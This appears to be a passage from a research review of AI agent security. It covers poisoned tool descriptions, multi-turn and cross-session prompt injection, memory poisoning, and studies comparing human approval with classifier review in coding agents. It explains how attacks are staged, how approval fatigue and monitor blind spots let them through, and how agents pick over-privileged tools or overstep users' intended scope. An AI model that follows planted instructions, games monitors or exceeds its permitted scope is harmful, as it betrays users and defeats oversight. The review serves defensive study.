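The first two rows are the closest this literature has to a test of adding one tool. Adding a neutral tool had no effect on any model, while adding one with a persuasive description led to data leaks in 59% of runs on average. Agents completed the same share of user tasks in both cases, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a leak.

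In the last row, the agent calls a fake tool that appears to be the right one, so the attacker does not need to persuade the model. Most user tasks then failed, but only because the fake tool did not return a believable result. Lee and colleagues expect that a real attacker could make it return one.

They also changed one field of the tool's definition at a time in a single scenario. A persuasive description worked in 93% of runs on average, and a label marking the tool as read-only worked in 87%. Text in the field that describes the tool's inputs always worked on Gemini but never on the other two models. Adding that text to the persuasive description lowered the success rate against Claude from 100% to 0%.

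These figures are unreliable because each model's rate is a multiple of 20% and so could come from as few as five runs. In the broader test across all four tasks, a read-only label on a tool with a different name worked only 6% of the time.

Two simple defences stopped all the main attacks. One rejected a second tool with the same name from a different source, and the other limited the data that third-party tools could receive. The agents still called the targeted tool in most attempts, but the data never reached the attacker. Counting calls instead of leaks would therefore have made the defences look like a failure.

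The attack requires a compromised script on the page, and Lee and colleagues used a software substitute for the browser's own WebMCP, so the rates may differ in real browsers. But poisoned descriptions also work on ordinary MCP servers. In *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark built on real servers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, yet it refused fewer than 3% of attacks. Many other attacks failed for reasons unrelated to the model recognising a threat.

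Which tool the attacker poisons also matters. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) poisoned four of the most frequently used tools in AgentDojo and added a malicious lookalike of the targeted tool. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini then succeeded significantly more often. Two agents with the same number of third-party tools could therefore differ greatly in exposure, depending on how much their ordinary work relies on those tools.

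### Powerful tools without an attacker

Unnecessary tools matter more because agents often use them even when no attacker is involved. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, gave eight models 544 tasks, each with three standard tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task. For instance, to change an employee's manager, an agent could use the normal personnel system or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the database.

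The standard tools returned a temporary error the first time the agent called them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones in 1.5% of tasks, and Qwen3-30B did so in 63.4%. When no tool failed, Qwen3-30B used a powerful tool in only 6.1% of tasks, so its use of powerful tools depended more on errors than on any initial preference for them.

The researchers then added each tool's privilege level to its description. This cut the early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on several models the agent only tried the standard tools first and then used a powerful one. Combining these labels with an instruction to use the least privilege possible worked better. On Qwen3.5-397B, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

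This study suggests that a powerful tool raises the chance of damage from ordinary mistakes, but it does not measure exploitability because it had no attacker. It also found that harmless text can change an agent's choices. When the notes gave typical response times instead of privilege levels, DeepSeek-v3.2 turned to powerful tools early in 30.7% of tasks, up from 18.6%.

### The missing experiment on tool count

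A researcher could isolate the effect of the number of tools by running one agent on the same tasks with 5, 10, 20 and 50 tools. The extra tools would be harmless and irrelevant to the tasks, and the attacker could adapt again each time the number changed. No study of this kind appears to have been published. The closest substitute is an experiment on libraries of saved code.

*EVOMAL* (2026) tests coding agents that save reusable pieces of code, called skills, and search for them later. The researchers planted eight malicious skills in libraries of different sizes.

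| Harmless skills in the library | Malicious share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12.5% | 60.1% |
| 128 | 6.2% | 44.4% |
| 232 | 3.4% | 41.8% |

Attacks succeeded less often in the larger libraries because harmless skills filled more of the search results. Adding tools can therefore make an agent less exploitable when it sees only a few at a time. This benefit would largely disappear if malicious tools were added at the same rate as harmless ones. Attacks still succeeded 19.6% of the time when the library contained a single malicious skill, about 0.4% of the total.

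A proper test would also have to account for how large catalogues affect the agent's ordinary work. Rai ran ten tasks with 42, 200 and 2,000 tools and no attacks. An agent that saw every description completed nine tasks with 42 tools and eight with 200. With 2,000, the descriptions no longer fitted in its context and it completed none. Attacks would fail there too, but that would not show that the agent was secure.

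The router's search step found all the tools a task needed only 65% of the time with 200 tools and 44% with 2,000. When the first selection fell short, the system let the agent search the full catalogue. This restored the agent's ability to finish its tasks, but it could also give an attacker access to tools that the router had kept out of reach. The zero in the 42-tool pilot may therefore not hold for larger catalogues.

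### The claim of a 92% risk from ten MCP servers

VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability* reports that deploying ten MCP plugins creates a 92% probability of exploitation. This widely repeated figure appears to link risk to the number of connections, but it does not measure how often attacks succeed. It comes from Pynt (2025), a company that sells API security products.

In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Yosef classified 281 popular MCP setups by two properties. He found that 72% exposed a sensitive capability, such as file access or running code, 13% accepted input from untrusted sources, such as email or webpages, and 9% did both. Yosef counted setups with both properties as "high-risk" and then estimated how often a combination of several servers would be high-risk. The press confused these estimates with the chance of exploitation, as did the company's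 own announcement, which calls them "exploitation risk".

*MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Yosef did not disclose the formula behind the estimates for several servers. The published shares allow a rough check. Suppose someone picks n servers at random, and the combination is high-risk if at least one accepts untrusted input and at least one has a sensitive capability. Since 87% of servers lack the first property, 28% lack the second and 24% lack both, the probability is:

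P(high-risk) = 1 − 0.87^n − 0.28^n + 0.24^n

| Servers | Pynt's figure | Random selection | 1 − 0.78^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 22% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% | 39% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 92% |

Selecting servers at random using the published shares gives much lower figures than Pynt's for every combination, so it cannot reproduce the 92%. The last column assumes that each server independently adds a 22% risk, and it matches Pynt's figures for three, five and ten servers almost exactly. That 22% equals 13% plus 9%, a sum that would count the servers with both properties twice. This may be a coincidence, and the formula does not fit the figures for one or two servers.

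Servers that look harmless individually can be combined to carry out an attack, so the general idea behind the claim is sound. Pynt's *State of MCP Security* describes an agent that fetched a webpage written by an attacker and passed it to a tool that ran it as a command. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that only 2 of 1,360 servers could each take in outside text, read private data and send it out on its own, so most routes for data theft need more than one server.

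However, Pynt's classification does not account for the model, the approval steps or the attacker's skill. The email assistant reads strangers' messages and can send mail, so it would count as high-risk with a single server, whether its model followed half of all planted instructions or almost none.

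## Experiments on the length of action chains

An action chain can be long in at least four senses, and attack success changes differently with each.

| Kind of length | Short and long versions in the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Steps in the user's task | Answering a question takes two tool calls, or twelve |
| Position of the attack | The planted message is the first item the assistant opens, or the ninth |
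| Turns the attacker gets | The attacker sends one message, or a series in which each builds on the last |
| Text in the context | The assistant reads one page of mail, or fifty |

In the experiments so far, attacks succeeded most often on tasks of medium length and less often when the planted text came later in the chain. Giving the attacker more turns usually raised the success rate. Extra text weakened some defences but made little difference to an undefended model. These results come from separate studies with different models, so they can't be combined into one effect of length.

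### Steps in the user's task

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 user tasks involving shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals gives 560 test cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent cannot plan every step in advance. For example, a large bank transfer may trigger a one-time password, which the agent then has to find in the user's inbox. Every task also includes a helpful instruction from an outside source, so an agent that ignores all such instructions will fail.

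The researchers sorted GPT-4o's results by task length. Under attack, the agent completed every two-step task but only 23.6% of tasks with more than ten steps. The attack success rate rose with task length up to around six steps and then fell.

The attack success rate may have fallen on long tasks because the agent often failed before it reached the attack, rather than because it became more resistant. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent has the same chance of getting through each. A completion rate of 23.6% then implies a chance of about 87% per step. The agent would read an attack placed after step two in 75% of runs, but one placed after step eight in only 32%. The attack success rate could therefore more than halve even if the agent obeyed every attack it read.

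The peak itself is also uncertain. The researchers compared different tasks rather than longer and shorter versions of the same task. With only 60 tasks spread over a wide range of lengths, a few unusually vulnerable ones could have produced the peak.

Comparing models gives some idea of how much an agent's incompetence hides its vulnerability to attack. Llama 3.3 70B completed only 10% of tasks with no attack present, and attacks on it succeeded 11.9% of the time. Meta SecAlign 70B, the same model with extra training against planted instructions, completed 55% of tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 9.0% of the time. The attack success rates are similar, but Llama's is low much more because it was poor at completing tasks.

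Newer models both completed more tasks than GPT-4o and resisted more attacks:

| Model | Tasks completed with no attack | Standard attack success rate | Success rate of attacks adapted to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 37.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 0.9% | 3.0% |

Incompetence can't explain these low rates, but the rates also don't show whether the peak disappears in stronger models. If GPT-4o's rate fell on long tasks because the agent got lost, a more capable agent that is equally resistant to attack should show a later peak or none. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.9% corresponds to about five successful attacks in 560 cases, which is too few to plot against task length. Li, Wen and colleagues also suspect that developers have trained newer models on the standard attack text. Testing whether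 the peak disappears would require attacks that succeed fairly often against a capable agent.

Longer tasks also made several defences much less useful. With AgentDojo's tool filter, which picks the agent's tools at the start, GPT-4o completed only 8.3% of tasks because the filter removed tools the agent needed later. Progent updates the agent's permissions as it works, but its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool, and GPT-4o completed 6.7% of tasks. Attack success fell to 4.2% with the filter and 1.7% with Progent, but both agents completed too few tasks to be useful.

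### Where in the chain the attack appears

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) varied the position of an attack in the chain while keeping the user's tasks the same. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each of its 20 tasks had a natural sequence of three tools, such as searching for a file, reading it and writing a note. Rashidi planted the attack in the result of the first, second or third tool call, or of a fourth or fifth call that no task required. An attack succeeded if the attacker's chosen target, such as an email address, appeared in the inputs to a tool that could act on it.

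The attack success rate fell from 60% at the first position to zero at the fourth. Rashidi also recorded whether the agent had made enough tool calls to reach the attack, which makes it possible to separate reaching an attack from following it:

| Position of the attack | Runs | Reached the attack | Followed it | Attack success rate | Share followed once reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
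| 2 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 1 |

Most of the first drop came from agents that finished early. In one scenario, the user asked which meetings were scheduled that week. The agent answered after checking the calendar, so it never opened the contact list that contained the attack. If the agent had kept following 67% of the attacks it reached, the rate at the second position would have been 23%. Reaching fewer attacks therefore accounts for 37 of the 40 percentage points lost between the first and second positions.

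The agent also seemed to follow a smaller share of the attacks that it reached later, but with samples this small, the difference between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.18). In one of the two successes at the third position, the agent skipped ahead and called the poisoned tool first, so the attack was the first thing it read. Without that run, the count is 1 of 6.

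Rashidi suggests that harmless results from earlier tools give the agent a firmer sense of its task, which makes a later instruction easier to dismiss. Rashidi also offers other explanations, including that the tasks on which an agent reaches a third tool may differ from those it finishes in one step. The results at positions four and five are weak evidence about long tasks, because the agent could reach those attacks only by making unnecessary calls.

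An attacker who knows the task can avoid much of the protection that position gives. Attacks on the four file tasks succeeded twice at the first position and three times at the second, since the agent usually had to find a file before it could read it. Rashidi recommends cleaning the first tool result, where 12 of the 18 successes occurred, but that would have left the file tasks exposed at the second position.

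An attacker could also plant text at every position. Attacks worked at one or more positions in 15 of the 20 scenarios, which suggests a success rate of about 75% if combining the attacks didn't change how well each one worked. The repeated-exposure formula for independent tries gives 71%, based on the success rates at each position. However, Rashidi tested each position in a separate run, and several planted messages in one run might reinforce one another or make the agent less likely to follow them.

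Limiting the number of turns had almost no effect because the agents usually finished within three steps. With limits of three, five and seven turns, attacks at the first position succeeded 60%, 60% and 65% of the time, and the rates at the second and third positions did not change. A summary diagram in the paper gives 10% for the three-turn limit, but the results table and the abstract contradict it. A limit could still matter for an agent that would otherwise read hundreds of messages.

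Rashidi repeated the position test on Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attack succeeded. In 9 of the 20 runs at the first position, the agent called no tools and so never read the attack. Those runs don't test its resistance, but it resisted the attack in all 11 runs where it did call a tool. Rashidi argues that Haiku's attack success rate would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% in a deployment that forced it to use tools, but those 11 runs don't support this.

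### How many turns the attacker gets

An attacker with several turns can gradually lead an agent towards a harmful action. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 644 attack cases in 28 simulated environments. Suppose the user asks the agent to add a calendar event and the attacker wants it to send an email. A crude attack simply tells the agent to send the email. A gradual attack first gives the agent a reason to search the mailbox, and the search results then give it a reason to send the email. In *AgentLAB*, a team of language models plans these steps, writes the planted text and revises it as the agent responds.

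The researchers compared this attack with a single planted message that told the agent to put the attacker's task first.

| Model | One planted message | Up to five turns | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 17.4 |
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 2.1 |
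| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

GPT-5.1 looked nearly secure against a single message, but the gradual attack succeeded about ten times as often as the single message. The extra turns made little difference against Gemini 3 Flash and none against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gradual attacker also had an advantage beyond the extra turns, because it could revise its text while the single message was fixed.

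Jiang and colleagues varied the maximum number of turns to isolate its effect. The attack success rate against GPT-4o rose to about 80% at five turns, while the rate against Qwen-3 levelled off at about 90% by the third. Some increase was almost guaranteed, since an attacker allowed five turns can stop after two. Allowing more revisions of the text produced smaller gains, so the number of turns probably mattered more than the number of revisions.

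Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% attack success rate applies only to this type of attack. Attacks that planted false user preferences in an agent's long-term memory for it to retrieve later succeeded against Sonnet 38.8% of the time. The benchmark's overall averages are a poor measure of planted-text attacks because two of its five attack types assume that the user is malicious.

Gradual attacks are not necessarily harder to detect. Repeating the user's request at each turn only cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 79.9% to 66.7%, but a small classifier for detecting instructions in tool results cut it to 12.7%. The classifier could also block legitimate work. In AgentDyn, where outside sources also give the agent useful instructions, a similar classifier stopped GPT-4o from completing any tasks.

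Another approach is to track where values come from. If an email address came from a stranger's message, software can block its use as a recipient, however many turns the attacker spent making it seem legitimate. ROPE, a defence that tracks the origin of values, kept the success rate of staged attacks at 0%. CaMeL also controls how information flows through an agent. In AgentDyn, no attacks against it succeeded, but it completed no tasks. It failed at the tasks mainly because it fixes the program of actions in advance, so the result is not evidence against tracking values itself.

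Attacks can also extend over several sessions. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in the OpenClaw agent framework against 77 such attacks. In an early session, the attacker plants, for example, a poisoned memory or a malicious skill, and a harmless-looking request in a later session triggers it. The attacker has direct access to the agent, as a malicious user would.

On average, 51% of these attacks ended in an unsafe outcome. GLM-4.7-Flash had the highest rate, at 74.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest, at 24.7%. Ordinary direct attacks on the same models averaged 35%, and direct attacks that a language model revised after each failure averaged 42%. Planted text in a single task averaged only 9%, but comparing against that figure doesn't isolate the effect of attack length, because the attacker is also different.

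The increase from 35% to 51% suggests that spreading an attack over several sessions helps a malicious user, though the two sets of attacks used different tasks. The change also varied by model. The rate rose from 50.0% to 74.0% for GLM-4.7-Flash but only from 21.7% to 27.3% for GPT-5.4, and it fell slightly for Claude Opus 4.6, from 28.3% to 24.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored every run, including its own, which is a reason for some caution about its lead.

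Memory that lasts between sessions also weakens the protection that short tasks provide. The email assistant might read a planted message on Monday, store a false rule about where to send budget files, and follow it in a two-step task on Friday. A measurement of only Friday's chain would leave out the steps on Monday that led to the attack.

### How much text is in the context

A long chain usually fills the agent's context with tool results. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of extra text directly, though on single calls to a language model instead of an agent. The model was asked to review an academic paper, and the attacker planted a fake note from the conference organisers with an instruction to give a score of 8 or 9 out of 9. The researchers varied how much of the paper the model received, while keeping the paper, the attack and the model (Llama-3.1-8B)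 the same.

| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | Meta SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

PromptLocate is designed to find and delete the planted text, and Meta SecAlign 8B is a version of the model trained to ignore it. The undefended model was already so vulnerable that extra text could hardly make it worse. But the extra text made the defences much less effective, and Meta SecAlign's performance fell from perfect to poor. A developer who tested it only on short inputs would get badly misleading results.

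The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The figures in the last row match the averages over all four of the benchmark's tasks: reviewing papers, screening CVs, reviewing code and summarising email. For paper review alone, Liu and colleagues elsewhere report 56% with PromptLocate and 100% with Meta SecAlign, so the increase may be larger than the table shows.

They suggest that extra text may dilute whatever signal a defence relies on, or that it may change how far the planted text is from the user's instructions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

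Attacks placed later in the document tended to succeed more often, the opposite of Rashidi's result. In the code review task, attacks succeeded 53% of the time at the start of the document, 85% in the middle and 87% at the end. The difference was smaller for email and absent for CVs, where attacks always worked. The model received the whole document every time, so it could not miss a late attack by stopping early, as an agent could. This fits the view that later attacks succeeded less often in Rashidi's study mostly because the agent didn't reach them. It also counts somewhat against the idea that earlier harmless text makes a model more resistant, although one long document is not the same as a series of tool results.

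The attack in these tests was easier than stealing a forecast because it changed the answer to the user's own question. The benchmark study with attacker goals closer to the user's task found that models resist such attacks less well. Newer models were still vulnerable. The same kind of attack succeeded 61% of the time on average against GPT-5.6. Without an attack, the model gave the attacker's preferred answer 8% of the time.

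### Benchmarks and hours-long tasks

Security benchmarks have become longer, but their tasks are still short compared with what agents now do. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, notes that agents work on tasks that take hours and occasionally close to a full day. It introduces ManipulationArena, whose tasks are several times longer than those in earlier tests:

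| Benchmark | Average steps per task |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 3.49 |
| AgentDyn | 7.10 |
| ManipulationArena | 23.35 |

An agent making one tool call a minute would make 480 calls in eight hours, about 20 times the average in ManipulationArena and nearly 140 times the average in AgentDojo. Extrapolating that far would be risky even from a clear trend, and AgentDyn's results rise and then fall within about ten steps.

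ManipulationArena contains 888 attack plans for 30 tasks, including office and medical work. The attacks are designed to change how the target agent interprets its goal without openly ordering it to do something else. Before the task begins, an attacking agent looks for steps that later decisions will depend on. In a scheduling task, for example, an early check of who is free determines which meeting times look acceptable many steps later. The attacking agent then adjusts its plan as it watches the target work.

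The average success rate across seven types of attack was nearly twice that of matching attacks from earlier benchmarks. This doesn't show that longer tasks double the risk, because the attacks were also new and adaptive, and the researchers kept only plans that had already worked in a validated run. Selecting past successes tends to raise the measured rate, as with the email attacks that Cheng and Tsao reused. The benchmark also has no shorter versions of the same tasks for comparison.

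*AgentDoG2* includes another collection, ATBench-Pro, with an average of 49 tool calls and about 57,500 tokens (word fragments) per record. It tests whether a monitor can recognise unsafe behaviour in a finished record, so it doesn't give an attack success rate for the agents. The results suggest that some models find long records harder to judge. GPT-6.1 Sol classified 94.9% of records correctly in an older benchmark that averaged fewer than two tool calls per record, but only 62.7% in ATBench-Pro. Some other models did as well or better on the longer records. Human reviewers might also lose concentration over a long session, but none of these tests measures that.

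A cleaner experiment would start with one set of tasks and lengthen them by adding harmless steps. Rashidi suggests padding the context with neutral tool results or making the early turns do nothing. The experimenter could first keep a single planted message at a fixed point, then move it, and finally add more planted messages in proportion to the length. For each run, the experimenter would need to record whether the agent read each planted message, whether it followed it, and whether it could still finish the user's task. The attacker would also need to be able to adapt again at each length.

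## Experiments on human approval and its automated replacements

An approval step stops only the harmful actions that the approver catches. If the approver catches a share c of them, removing the step multiplies the number that go through by 1/(1 − c), provided the agent proposes the same actions either way. Removing an approver who catches 90% lets through ten times as many harmful actions, while removing one who catches 10% increases the number by only about 11%. In experiments, c has ranged from about 5 to 90%, depending on who reviews the action, what they can see and how many requests they have already answered.

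### People and a classifier on the same commands

Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, a classifier built on a second language model reviews risky actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the switch for most subscribers in August 2026 and presented the evidence for it, including a large experiment on how well people review an agent's actions.

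Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Of these commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%).

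| | Tester approved | Tester blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 |
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 |

By the formula above, removing the human reviewers would have let through 16% more dangerous commands, while removing the classifier would have let through nine times as many. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

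Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic does not report how it chose when each dangerous command appeared. Part of the decline could therefore come from people who click quickly being more likely to reach 50 requests.

Other groups of people might do better or worse. Anthropic was testing its own product, on testers who were not working on their own code. A developer whose own database was at stake might read more carefully, but people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make them look routine. A reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without the false alarm rate, which Anthropic had earlier measured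 at 0.4% on its employees' ordinary work.

Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, the classifier would still catch more than twice as many as the developers.

The earlier worked example assumed that the email assistant's user fails to stop 30% of harmful requests. If the user instead fails to stop 86%, as these testers did, each planted message succeeds 0.86% of the time with an approval step, compared with 1% without one.

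### Approval rates and fatigue

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions people catch, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were harmful. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine, but argues that such a high rate suggests reflexive clicking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

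People may also approve a request because it tells them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

If people tire, asking them more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) derives this result from a model of a tiring reviewer, without testing it on people. Anthropic's figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, any of which could be the dangerous one, and its user catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. The average is then 8%:

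(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%

If the software asked about only the 50 riskiest actions, the user would catch 17% of any dangerous ones among them. Asking less often would be safer if those 50 included more than 47% of all the dangerous actions.

Attackers could also deliberately cause approval fatigue, or show the approver a harmless-looking summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the approval of individual actions as "already showing strain" and cites researchers at Google DeepMind who anticipate both kinds of attack.

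### What an automated reviewer can judge

Auto mode lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. The classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside tools. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so the planted instruction never reaches it and a hijacked agent can't influence its decision with a persuasive explanation. A separate filter scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

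The classifier works in two stages. The first decides quickly and blocks when in doubt, and the second reasons about whatever the first blocked. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary tool calls, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
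| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. The article concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

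In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the limits of the user's request were deliberately ambiguous. It missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause of such misses. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks. In one type of task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions in total. For 132 of these, neither the request nor any tool result contained the rule that the action broke.

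The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product's reviewer judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | After stating the limits | Permitted actions blocked | After stating the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rates come from only 24 out-of-scope actions. On three passes over the same requests, its reviewer approved 13, 10 and 16 of these actions. The improvement after stating the limits is well outside that range.

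Stronger reviewer models did not solve the problem. With a larger OpenAI model, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to complete its reviews and the software treats a refusal as a block. Stating the limits also changed what the agents did, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 complete reruns.

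These tests had no attacker, so they do not measure protection against planted instructions. They do suggest that a human approver could catch actions that are wrong only because of a rule the user knows but never wrote down, such as deleting a colleague's files. Most of the commands in Anthropic's experiment would have been dangerous whoever had asked for them, which a classifier can recognise.

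Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that developers cannot remove people from security decisions. They found approval steps in 15 of the 21 production agents they examined in April 2026. They also object to guarding one language model with another, since an attacker who can manipulate the first may be able to manipulate the second.

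Hiding tool results from the classifier partly answers that objection, but it can also lead to more misses. Yang and colleagues found that when a request stated its limits, showing reviewers the tool results cut misses from 9% to 2% across ten model settings. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only an ID number, so the reviewer needs an earlier tool result to learn whose job it is. But tool results can also carry planted instructions, so developers have to weigh identifying targets more reliably against exposing the reviewer to attacks.

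### The same check on different models

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test agents against planted instructions with and without automated review. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Agent | ASR per attempt, no checks | ASR per attempt, automated review |
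|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, review cut successful attacks from about 137 to 42 in 720 attempts, so removing it would more than triple the attack success rate. If the Claude average covers the three models named in the results, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. That left review almost nothing to stop, so the test can't measure how well Claude Code's reviewer stops such attacks.

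The effect of a checkpoint therefore depends on the model. Switching off automated review increases both agents' autonomy in the same way, but it adds a large risk for GPT-5.6 Sol and no measurable risk for Claude. An experimenter who tested only one of them might misjudge how much approval steps matter in general.

These figures can't be used to rank the two reviewers, because each one checked a different model's actions. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. The tests used a fixed set of attacks that Trajectory Labs had optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Even at face value, no successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with attacks working in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. In late August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said got past auto mode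 80% of the time.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so the miss rate on ordinary work could be quite different.

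### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, scoring how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

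These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they do not show which mode is safer. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then in 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then have the higher overall rate of serious harm, despite having the lower rate among flagged sessions.

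The flagging rates could easily differ. For example, if a blocked command is enough to flag a session, auto mode will add many flagged sessions in which the classifier prevented the harm. Users also choose their own mode, and they may keep manual approval for work where mistakes would do the most harm. The comparison is consistent with the controlled experiment but adds little evidence.

### What the approver can see

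*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions when an approval request gives them more information. Many of the paper's attacks end in a step that looks innocent. For example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

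The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, for a total of 960.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Inputs, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
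| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Removing the simplest of these approval steps would let through 1.8 times as many unsafe actions, and removing the most informative one would let through 4.1 times as many. The increase therefore depends on the design of the request as well as on the person answering it.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two interfaces differed only in how they arranged the facts, and the gap between them could be due to chance. The adjusted gap was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The fourth interface did not help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe requests with either design.

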